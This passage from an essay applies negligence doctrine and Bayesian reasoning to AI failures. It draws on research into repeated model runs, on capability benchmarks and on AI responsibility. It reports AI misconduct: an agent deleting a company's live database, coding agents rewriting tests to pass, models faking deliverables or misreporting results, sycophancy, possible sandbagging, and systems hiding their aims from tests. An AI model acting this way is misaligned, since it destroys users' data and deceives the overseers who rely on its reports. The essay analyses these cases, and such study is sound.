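Since jurors may rely on circumstantial evidence anyway, Kahn and Lopatka suspect that a special instruction mainly biases them towards claimants. They gave volunteers three accident stories, one favouring the claimant, one favouring the defendant and one evenly balanced, and read the instruction to only some of the volunteers. In two of the stories, those who heard it sided with the claimant more often, but the results were too weak to establish a bias. The experiment also did not show that the instruction made jurors less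 confused.

### How likely is fault after a failure?

Whether a type of accident usually comes from negligence is a question about probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. Suppose someone does a job either with due care or with some fault, and the job fails. The odds that they were at fault are then:

P(failure given fault) × P(fault) ÷ [P(failure given due care) × P(due care)]

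The table applies the formula to three imaginary workers. Each fails in 20 percent of the jobs in which they are at fault. They differ in how often they are at fault and in how often they fail despite taking care.

| Worker | At fault | Fails despite care | Failures with fault, per 100,000 jobs | Failures despite care, per 100,000 jobs | Chance that a failure involved fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
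| Novice | 5% | 10% | 1,000 | 9,500 | about 10% |
| Expert | 2% | 0.1% | 400 | 98 | about 80% |
| Nearly faultless expert | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2 | about 100 | about 2% |

When the novice fails, the job was most likely just too hard for him. The ordinary expert rarely finds a job too hard, so her few failures are mostly due to carelessness. The nearly faultless expert is even better, but her failures are the weakest evidence of fault in the table, because she is careless even less often than she is unlucky.

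Greater skill therefore makes a failure stronger evidence of fault only if it reduces innocent failures by a larger factor than it reduces faults. Between the novice and the ordinary expert, the rate of innocent failure falls a hundredfold, while the rate of fault falls only from 5 percent to 2 percent. Between the two experts, the rate of fault falls two-hundredfold and the rate of innocent failure stays the same. Anyone who argues that a more capable AI system deserves more suspicion when it fails assumes an improvement like the one from the novice to the ordinary expert.

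The doctrine's traditional wording makes this easy to miss. The nearly faultless expert fails in only one careful job in 1,000, so her failure is not something that ordinarily happens without negligence. A juror who followed the wording literally could find her negligent, and would be wrong 98 times in 100. The third Restatement's test, whether such accidents ordinarily happen *because of* negligence, is better because it compares negligence with innocent causes. Given her rate of innocent failures, fault is the likelier cause only if she is at fault in more than about one job in 200.

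The circumstances of a particular accident can also change the probability of fault. Twerski discusses a plane that crashes during a severe storm, which may have caused wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can bring down a careful pilot. The Restatement would leave the jury to weigh the storm against the inference of fault. Twerski thinks a judge should hesitate to let the case reach a jury, because the storm is hard evidence, whereas a generalisation about plane crashes can't establish what this pilot did. But much depends on how far the storm raised the risk of innocent failure. If it raised the ordinary expert's chance of innocent failure from 0.1 percent to 5 percent, the probability of fault would drop from 80 percent to about 8 percent. If it only doubled that chance, fault would still be about 67 percent likely, and throwing out the claim would be a mistake.

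The 20 percent figure is also generous, because most careless moments harm nobody. Leslie Norman's *Road Traffic Accidents* (1962) estimates that drivers make one error every two miles but have only one collision every 61,000 miles, or one for every 30,500 errors. Suppose backup systems caught so many of the ordinary expert's lapses that only 0.2 percent of her faulty jobs failed, while her innocent failures stayed as common as before. The chance that a failure involved fault would then be about 4 percent.

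### Why careful people slip

Judges don't have such figures when they decide whether to allow the inference, but Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, argues that they behave roughly as if they did. He starts from a puzzle in the economics of law. Under the Hand formula, sensible people should hardly ever be negligent, because a required precaution costs less than paying damages, yet good drivers keep failing to look for pedestrians.

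Grady's answer is that some precautions last and others have to be repeated. Once a landlord has installed a fire escape, it protects the tenants for decades, but a driver has to look for pedestrians every few seconds. Grady calls an inadvertent failure to take a required precaution a compliance error. People make more of these errors when they must repeat a precaution more often, because they have less time to remember it and fewer ways to remind themselves. A building manager can put an annual boiler inspection on a list, but a driver can't use a list to remember each look for pedestrians.

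Frequent precautions also leave less room for innocent accidents. Grady imagines someone walking through a museum who needs to look around perhaps five times a minute. If he bumps into something, it may well have moved into his path between looks. If he is carrying a priceless Ming vase, he ought to look 50 times a minute. Hardly anything can then reach him unseen unless he misses a look, and he is more likely to miss one when he has to look so often. If he breaks the vase, the best explanation is that he missed a look.

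When someone fails to look or inspect, the omission rarely leaves a trace, so victims of compliance errors often need the doctrine. After a fire, anyone can see that a building had no fire escape, but they can't see whether someone forgot to test the alarm.

### Airliners and crab boats

In *Haasman v. Pacific Alaska Air Express* (1951), an airliner flying from Alaska to Seattle disappeared in normal weather with everyone on board. Nobody knew what had gone wrong, but the court held that a jury could infer negligence. In *Walston v. Lambertsen* (1965), a crab-fishing boat was lost in equally good weather, and the court found too little evidence of negligence. Courts have also been slower to infer negligence when small private planes crash.

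Grady attributes the difference to safety equipment. An airliner has radar, backup systems and many gauges, which prevent most of the accidents that care alone could not. But the equipment works only if people inspect, calibrate and watch it, and each of these tasks is another chance to make a mistake. A crab boat has little equipment to neglect, and the sea can sink it even if everyone is careful. Amelia Earhart's plane, which disappeared in 1937, was more like the crab boat. An accident is therefore the strongest evidence of fault in the safest activities, and Grady thinks a nuclear meltdown would be exceptionally strong evidence.

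The same reasoning explains why passengers hurt by a sudden drop usually win against the owner of a lift but not against an airline. A well-maintained lift rarely plunges, so a plunge suggests that someone skipped the maintenance. Turbulence in clear air can throw a plane about even when the crew are careful. Grady predicts that if someone invented a reliable turbulence detector, more airline passengers would win, because a jolt would then suggest that nobody had been watching the display.

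Other explanations fit some of the cases equally well. Grady cites a Tennessee court that applied the doctrine to the crash of a small commercial plane, although the state's supreme court had refused to apply it to a small private one. If only the number of gauges mattered, the plane's size should have mattered more than whether it was commercial. Grady could answer that commercial flying demands more frequent checks whatever the plane's size, but the judges may instead have expected more of people who carry passengers for money.

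Under Grady's theory, a safety improvement can also weaken the case against a defendant. In the life cycle he describes, early planes often crashed despite everyone's care, so a crash was weak evidence of negligence. Radar then prevented many of those crashes but gave pilots a screen they could forget to check, so a crash became stronger evidence of negligence. If a computer later watches the screen and sounds an alarm, it may prevent more lapses than unavoidable accidents, and a crash becomes weaker evidence again. As in the table, a new technology weakens the inference of negligence on Grady's account only if it reduces lapses more than it reduces innocent accidents. Writing in 1994, he thought most new technology was still strengthening the inference.

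An AI system could belong to either stage. One that takes over a dull check may resemble the computer watching the radar screen, because it removes the lapses that bored people are prone to. But its owners must test it, monitor it and restrict its access to other systems, and they can neglect any of these tasks. It is also unclear whether software has lapses like a pilot's. A fixed program that misreads one kind of image may misread it every time, which is different from forgetting a precaution one normally takes.

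### Is every lapse a fault?

Even when a lapse clearly caused an accident, a court must still decide whether the lapse was negligent. In *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co.* (1931), a roller coaster needed an employee to brake each car as it approached one curve. Once, for unexplained reasons, he didn't, and the car left the track. The judges saw no need for *res ipsa loquitur*, because failing to brake was "clear negligence itself".

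The lawyer in *Myers v. Beem* (1985) fared better. He had agreed to represent a man whose hospital trolley had crashed into a metal beam, but forgot to file the claim until it was too late to sue the hospital. When the client sued him instead, he admitted that he had "screwed up", but the jury found in his favour. The appeal court let the verdict stand because the law does not require lawyers to be infallible.

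Grady thinks courts usually follow the roller-coaster rule. They generally require people to take every precaution every time, which nobody can do for long, just as Austin's golfer can't hole every short putt. A surgeon who forgets to count the sponges before closing a wound can't ask the jury to excuse it as an innocent slip, and Grady knew of no driver who had escaped liability for running a red light with that excuse. Courts make exceptions for emergencies and for events such as an unforeseeable blackout at the wheel.

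One objection is that penalising every lapse amounts to strict liability. Grady agrees, and calls this part of the law a "pocket of strict liability" within negligence. A sensible person would accept some lapses, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause. De Mot and Depoorter (2010), in *Technology & Torts*, give the example of a nurse who must operate a machine properly 500 times a year. If she has four hours of training, which costs $5,000, she will remember how 99 percent of the time. If she has 20 hours, which costs $25,000, she will always remember. In their calculation, each lapse carries a 2 percent chance of $100,000 of harm. The shorter training leaves five lapses a year, with an expected cost of $10,000, so it makes no sense to spend another $20,000 to prevent them. The nurse is still liable if one of the five hurts a patient.

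De Mot and Depoorter add that the fear of being sued can cause lapses. A doctor who anxiously checks a dialysis machine every ten minutes may forget to check another machine that needs it too.

Grady defends the rule on practical grounds. A careful driver's rare lapse looks exactly like a lapse by a driver who seldom bothers to look. To tell them apart, a court would have to examine each defendant's character, with friends and colleagues testifying about their usual habits. Courts avoid this expense by making both kinds of driver pay. As with learner drivers, the rule decides who bears the loss without deciding who deserves blame.

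This distinction affects what an accident shows. The ordinary expert in the table was at fault in 400 of her 498 failures per 100,000 jobs. Suppose 300 of those 400 came from lapses that she had done everything sensible to prevent. A court following the roller-coaster rule would still count all 400, so the probability of legal fault would remain 80 percent. But she would deserve blame for only 100 of the 498 failures, or about 20 percent. People who cite the legal doctrine to support moral suspicion of an expert are using the probability of legal fault when they need the probability of blameworthiness.

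Some economists go further than Grady and regard *res ipsa loquitur* as strict liability in effect. He rejects this because an airline can still escape liability by proving that it took care. Strict liability also wouldn't explain why courts treat airliner crashes differently from private plane crashes, since passengers can't prevent either.

### A self-driving car in San Francisco

In December 2017 a self-driving car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began changing lanes to the left in heavy traffic in San Francisco. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist riding between the lanes behind it, moved up into the space it was leaving. When a minivan ahead slowed and closed the gap the car was moving into, the car returned to its original lane and knocked Nilsson over. The police blamed him for overtaking when it wasn't safe. He sued General Motors in *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018),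 alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the claim.

In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) agrees with Nilsson's lawyer. Byrne never had to find out what went on inside Boadle's warehouse, because the court could infer from the events outside that something had gone wrong there. Casey argues that a court can draw the same inference about a robot's software from what the robot did. Casey was answering the many legal scholars who had argued that negligence law could not cope with self-driving cars, because victims would never find the fault among millions of lines of code. Some of them had proposed strict liability or an entirely new system of compensation.

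Events outside the car are also unusually well documented, because a self-driving car has to record its surroundings to steer. Between 2014 and September 2018, companies reported at least 120 accidents involving such cars in California, and 86 of the cars were driving themselves at the time. According to Casey, the authorities settled who was at fault in every case without examining the code, and found the car at fault in only two of the 86. Where the cause remains unexplained despite the records, he would let the victim rely on the doctrine, so that the manufacturer has to produce evidence in its defence or risk losing.

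Casey concedes that nobody had yet formally used *res ipsa loquitur* to find a self-driving car at fault. His Californian examples are weak support for doing so. If the records show that a human driver ran into the back of a stationary self-driving car, investigators know what happened and don't need to infer anything from the type of accident. Good records make the doctrine less necessary, and it is mostly useful in the few cases they don't explain.

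When the evidence does not point to a negligent human, Casey would presume that the robot was at fault. But ruling out human negligence doesn't show that the robot was at fault, because even a well-designed car can crash through bad luck. A court needs some idea of how often that happens, and nobody has had time to find out for a new technology. The judges who inferred negligence from a missing airliner in 1951 could draw on decades of experience with aircraft.

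Casey himself warns that comparison with human accidents can't reliably fill that gap. When a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief watched the dashcam footage and at first thought the company was probably not to blame, because Herzberg had stepped out of the shadows too suddenly for a human driver to stop. But the car also had radar and lidar, which senses objects with laser light, and both work in the dark. The accident was therefore strong evidence that something was wrong with the car, even though it would have been bad luck for a human driver.

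### When a hospital's AI is wrong

Lawyers have similarly proposed that courts infer negligence from the failures of AI systems that read scans or recommend treatments in English hospitals. Such a system usually can't give a doctor reasons she can check, and she may have every reason to trust it, so calling her negligent for following its advice would often be unfair. The hospital owes the patient a duty of care, but the patient can't identify anything it did wrong. Comparing the system with a rival may not help, because two equally accurate systems can misjudge different patients. An inference of negligence would give the patient a way to sue. English judges have long drawn such inferences about surgery, as in *Cassidy v. Ministry of Health* (1951), in which a man treated for two stiff fingers left hospital with four.

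An ordinary misdiagnosis would be weak evidence of fault. Suppose a system misreads 1 percent of scans even when everyone has built and used it carefully. Suppose also that the hospital is at fault in handling 2 percent of scans, perhaps because it skipped an update, and that the system misreads a fifth of those. Only about 29 percent of the misread scans would then involve any fault. These patients are like the one in *Farber*, whose bones could easily have broken without anyone being careless.

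A glaring error seems to be stronger evidence of fault. One algorithm rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The hospitals that supplied its data had routinely sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital relied on this rating to send an asthmatic home, and the patient died, a judge might reasonably infer that nobody had tested the system properly. But the judge would need to know how the error arose, because even a carefully tested system can make mistakes that no competent doctor would make. Judges also have wide discretion over when to draw the inference, so patients could not count on it.

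### Whose fault would it be?

Even when an accident obviously came from negligence, a claimant has to connect that negligence to the defendant. This was easy in Boadle's case because only his workers were handling the barrel. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, those possibly at fault included Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself. A log can show which command the agent ran and which token it used, but not whether Anthropic had tested the model well enough. In *Ybarra*, the court allowed a patient to sue a whole group of people, but he had been unconscious in their care. PocketOS wasn't similarly helpless, and it had left the token in a file.

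The scale on which companies use AI also makes it harder to infer from a failure that the developer was careless. Suppose a carefully developed agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, and a carelessly developed one fails once in 10,000. If each performs ten million tasks a year, the careful developer can expect 100 failures and the careless one 1,000. Both are practically certain to have some, so knowing that an agent has failed somewhere doesn't show which kind of developer made it. The failure rate would show this, but a victim who knows of only one failure can't calculate the rate without the developer's records.

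## Do the failures of capable AI systems look like faults or mistakes?

Researchers can run an AI model on the same task many times, restoring the starting conditions before each run. A hospital cannot have a surgeon repeat the same operation on the same patient to see how often her hand slips. Researchers have used repeated runs to measure how often models fail, on which kinds of work, and whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way every time. Few of them were thinking about excuses, but their results bear on whether a capable system could have done better.

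### What "can" means for a model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what they can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. The headline figure uses 50 percent reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour.

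A model that "can do" a 27-hour job may still have an excuse for failing at a two-hour one. The 27-hour figure is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and horizons shrink quickly when the required reliability goes up. In February 2026 METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database, at 14 hours 30 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon at only 1 hour 3 minutes. It could therefore be expected to fail about one in five tasks that take an expert an hour. The gap was narrower for the older GPT-5, whose horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

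A 50 percent success rate can also arise in different ways. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks, ten times each, and succeeds in 100 of the 200 attempts. It might always solve ten of the tasks and never solve the other ten, in which case its failures look like inability. Or it might solve every task five times out of ten, which makes it more like Austin's golfer, who misses a kind of putt he often makes. A time horizon doesn't distinguish between these cases, although "it couldn't have done better" is a far more plausible excuse in the first.

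Performance also varies greatly between kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on the recent METR tests that called for judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but not where success is vague or slow to appear.

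Even within software and research, benchmark results may overstate a model's ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index of ability, and employees' requests are messier than test questions. Still, a gap that large makes general ability weak evidence of specific ability, the ability to do this job on this occasion.

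### Scattered errors and consistent ones

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), from a research programme run by Anthropic, is the study that comes closest to sorting failures by type. It examines whether advanced systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being switched off. The models usually answered each question at least 30 times.

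From these repeated answers the researchers calculated two components of error. Bias is the part that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all of its error comes from random variation between attempts.

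For software repairs, the researchers recorded a 1 for each automatic test the model's code passed and a 0 for each it failed, then took the squared distance between these results and a perfect score. These imaginary agents each make 30 attempts at a job with just one test, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Passes out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
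| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 29 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 97% |

The incoherence in the last column necessarily equals the pass rate. If the pass rate is p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so dividing the variance by the error gives p. When an agent fails a test that it nearly always passes, the measure therefore classifies the failure as almost entirely scatter, whatever caused it. Multiple-choice questions need a different formula, based on the probabilities the model gives each answer, but it splits the error in a similar way.

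The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every model and every kind of task. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They split each model's answers at the median length, and the longer half was substantially more incoherent, even though both halves were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one safety question, about disconnection, almost every time.

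Size had a less consistent effect. The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as scattered as those of smaller models or more so, and that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

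The study also surveyed people's views of AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations. One group ranked them by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, however, and a large company may look incoherent just because it does many things at once.

Scatter in a model's failures weakens the excuse of inability. A model that fails at a job six times in 30 under the same conditions can do the job, at least in the loose sense in which the golfer could have holed the putt. The excuse is stronger if the model fails all 30 times. But a model may also fail consistently because training has taught it to do something else, and bias includes both kinds of failure. A drone that always misses to the left and a drone that always shoots people in hats are equally consistent,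 but only the first lacks an ability.

### Objections to the Hot Mess study

Critics quickly pointed out that incoherence measures the scattered share of a model's error, not the total amount. Suppose a weak model fails 400 times in 1,000 tasks, and 100 of those failures are scattered. A stronger one fails 50 times, and 40 of those are scattered. Incoherence has risen from 25 to 80 percent, even though the stronger model makes fewer errors of both kinds. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent by this measure.

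Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they measure what errors are like, not how often they happen. In a plain-language version of the paper, they call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", which is a fairer summary than the paper's own emphasis on larger models being more incoherent. The finding about length is much stronger. Some critics consider it trivial, since anyone makes more slips on a harder task, but that doesn't explain why the longer answers to the *same* question were more scattered.

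The more serious complaint is that the study's design leaves out deliberate deception. A system that hid its aims until it could act on them would do well on a test, and its few errors might look like random mistakes. Defenders of the study reply that such a system would show bias, because it would keep steering towards the same wrong outcome. But the bias would show only if the test included a situation in which the system stopped pretending, and a multiple-choice science exam is unlikely to include one.

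The study also leaves out badly chosen training goals. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious problem of this kind, but they warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore give little reason to doubt that misdirected training causes many failures elsewhere.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that consistency is not the same as correctness. She is worried about a model that passes its checks while its answers slowly move away from the truth, perhaps because of a later round of training, so that it is neither random nor pursuing a wrong goal. This is partly unfair to the study, which compares answers with correct ones and would count a steady departure from them as bias. But that works only where someone has the correct answers, and a hospital or bank that uses a model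 often doesn't. (Kinne founded a venture that offers a method for detecting such drift, so she has an interest in the problem.)

### Why randomness is not an excuse

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. The example contrasts with malice, as intended, but not with fault. If a human operator let a reactor melt down because he was reading poetry, hardly anyone would call it a mistake in the sense of a failure despite due care.

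Many negligent acts are scattered in this way. The compliance errors Grady describes are irregular and serve no purpose, yet courts usually hold people liable for them. A driver who looks before changing lanes 999 times and forgets once has an error incoherence close to 1, but that does not lessen the harm to the motorcyclist he hits.

Consistent errors may also be innocent. Suppose a carefully tested system misreads every scan from patients with a rare condition that no doctor had described when the developer trained it. The errors are all bias, but nobody could have foreseen them. Whether errors are variance or bias therefore doesn't determine whether they are faults or mistakes, and neither does whether the failure was an "industrial accident".

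Some precautions, such as averaging repeated answers, are more useful when errors are scattered. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If an agent has a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.02 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.06.

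The researchers note that this is often impractical for agents, because nobody can undo an action in the world and try again. But an agent's operator can collect several proposed commands before carrying any out. If seven of eight runs would have stopped to ask before deleting a storage volume, comparing them would have exposed the eighth. Under the Hand formula, a few extra runs cost very little compared with losing a company's only live database. An operator who skips this check can't easily use the error's randomness as an excuse, because that randomness is why the check would have worked. The check would not have caught a consistent error, which all eight runs would share.

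### When incompetence comes from training

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, the essay with the drone that shoots people in hats, explains two familiar chatbot failings the same way.

One is hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. The essay attributes this to the way developers score answers in training. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with only a 10 percent chance of guessing correctly gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so training favours guesses. If a wrong answer lost a point instead, the same guess would lose 0.8 of a point on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50 percent likely to be right. Models can produce the words "I don't know", but on this account the scoring trained them not to.

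The other is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A model can disagree as easily as it can agree, but the people who rate its answers in training tend to prefer agreeable ones. Their ratings are partly justified, because users do want a model to be polite and to accept correction when it has made an error. But it is hard to reward those habits without also rewarding agreement with a user who is wrong.

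According to the essay, some coding agents also rewrite the tests so that their code passes. These agents are good at passing tests, which is what their training rewarded.

If this is right, it lends some support to step 2 of the argument for presuming fault, since many failures that look like inability would be ones the system could have avoided. The essay also argues that a drone that can't aim kills only by chance, while one that has learned to shoot people in hats becomes more dangerous as its aim improves.

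The commenter who thought the essay's definition would cover any buggy program also offered a narrower one. On this view, alignment became worth studying because it described a new kind of risk, in which a machine behaves as though it were actively hostile. Ordinary software already does things people don't want. If a payroll program pays everyone twice, it is doing what its code specifies, and calling it misaligned doesn't help explain the error.

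The complaint is fair about the word but doesn't refute the distinction. The drone in the example isn't hostile to anyone, but its problem is clearly different from a crooked gunsight, and a better gunsight would make that problem worse. The test is whether more ability, with the same aims, would have prevented the failure. For sycophancy it clearly would not, because a more able flatterer is better at flattery, so the failing comes from training.

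The test gives a mixed result for hallucination. A model with more knowledge would have got the fact right, so its ignorance is a gap in competence. Its failure to admit that ignorance results from the scoring. The essay is persuasive about the scoring but barely covers the gap in competence, and a lawyer who relied on an invented precedent would have grounds to complain about both the ignorance and the failure to admit it.

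### Ordinary incompetence in late 2026

The essay's argument works best for things a model can clearly do, such as leaving a file alone. But in recent tests of paid work, many failures were on jobs that no model seems able to do to a professional standard.

The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, the same as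 GPT-6 Astra in October and 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Some of the mistakes were surprisingly basic for systems this capable. According to Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a graph too crowded to read, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style to copy.

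The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents succeed at freelance jobs. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the index contains 240 real projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in 23 fields from architecture to audio production. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

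Progress that fast suggests that many of the earlier failures came from a lack of ability. If a stronger successor can do a job that every earlier model failed, the earlier ones probably couldn't do it. Epoch has seen similar progress, and dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. Lack of ability isn't certain to be the cause, because developers change a model's training goals as well as its abilities. The index's testers also changed their methods. By July they had added a second agent that opened each piece of work, checked it against the client's brief as a fussy customer would, and sent it back for correction. 新智元 reports that with this change, spending more produced better work. To the extent that the checking helped, some earlier failures were due more to a lack of checking than to a lack of ability.

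Research is another area where the limits look real. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gains, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. It would be odd to say that the agents could have made the discovery but training had directed them toward other goals.

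Other failures in the same tests fit the essay better. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished object, and a reviewer could detect the fakery only by opening the model file and inspecting its shape. Owen and Bye warn in their article's subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise" about its ability to automate research. An agent may be unable to build the object or make the discovery, but reporting that it has failed takes no special skill. Its inability may therefore excuse the poor work but not the false account of it.

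Astra's empty runs are harder to classify. It may have lacked the judgement to suspect its own set-up, or it might have found the error if it had checked. In the November tests, Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts, which fits either explanation.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks that simple errors and hallucinations no longer account for the unevenness of the best models, which makes their weak points harder to describe. This also makes them harder for users to predict. Someone who has watched a model write excellent code has little reason to expect it to misread its own experiment, and may assume that such a basic error was careless. A model may also underperform on purpose, which makes a claim of inability harder to verify.

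### What the measurements reveal about the odds of fault

The tests of real work measure the overall failure rate, which counts faulty and innocent failures together, so they don't directly measure any of the rates needed to apply Bayes' rule.

Failures involving fault can't outnumber jobs involving fault, so the probability that a failure involved fault is at most the overall rate of fault divided by the rate of failure. Fable 5.2 failed on 58.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If it was at fault in 10 percent of all the projects, fault was involved in at most about 17 percent of the failures, even if every project involving fault failed. On work this hard, presuming that a failure involved fault would usually be wrong unless fault were very common.

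This limit disappears on easy work. Suppose an agent fails at a routine job once in 1,000 attempts. Either fault or bad luck, occurring at that same low rate, could account for every failure. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine job, and people are most inclined to suspect fault in such cases, where the overall failure rate is least informative.

Repeated runs could show how often an agent fails innocently at a particular job. If it made every check that a careful operator would make and still failed in 12 runs out of 30, its rate of innocent failure would be about 40 percent. But someone would first have to decide which checks due care requires, then sort the runs by whether the agent made them. Hägele and colleagues instead sorted errors by consistency, and an inconsistent error may come from either a skipped check or bad luck.

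The argument for suspecting more capable systems also requires innocent failures to be falling faster than faults, and no one knows whether they are. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's failure rate on the Remote Labor Index fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. If faults caused failures in 5 percent of projects throughout, their share of all failures rose from about 5 to 8.5 percent. If such faults became half as common, their share fell to about 4 percent. The published scores are consistent with both possibilities. According to a comment beneath the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6 percent of failures in the index were work below professional standard, and another 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed files. An agent could fail in either way because it lacked the skill or because it didn't check its work. To tell these apart, reviewers would also have to record details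 such as whether the agent had opened the finished file before sending it to the client.

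## Can an AI system itself be at fault?

A toddler who releases a handbrake needs no excuse, because nobody can fairly blame a toddler for anything. If AI systems are exempt in the same way, they need no excuse for their failures either, however good they are at their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causing harm from having the powers that make someone open to blame for it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database caused the loss, but young children cause losses too, so this alone doesn't show that the agent can be blamed.

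Pleading incapacity can remove blame, but it also gives others a reason to withhold trust. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, points out that a driver who pleads incompetence may avoid a speeding fine but lose her licence. Likewise, anyone who defends an AI agent by saying that it is only a program gives its users a good reason not to let it handle their data unsupervised.

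### Control over what it does

Philosophers usually hold that an agent can be responsible only if it controls its actions, responds to reasons and understands that some acts are wrong. Some add that sanctions must be able to affect the agent.

Control is the easiest of these to find in current systems. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that a system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through those goals and beliefs. A system can meet these conditions while obeying the laws of physics, as humans do. It meets them if we need to mention goals and choices to explain its behaviour well. For example, saying that a system deleted a volume because it was trying to fix a credential mismatch and took the volume for a test copy explains far more than listing the numbers the model computed. List doesn't claim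 that any current system has free will, and he describes free will only as a common precondition for moral responsibility.

His test of control has two conditions: the agent would not have acted without the intention, and it would act the same way again with the same intention in similar circumstances. Someone who raises an arm to vote meets both. A scattered failure may not meet the second. If the agent would delete the volume in only one run out of eight, its aim usually leads it to do something else. But a careful driver's rare lapse also fails the test, and people still blame the driver, so the test works better for deliberate acts than for lapses.

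Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models choose anything. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and a procedure then picks one, often partly at random. Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice, and that a responsible agent must be able to regard its actions as its own, answer for them, and have thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same of a language model's output, even when the model writes out several lines of reasoning and selects one.

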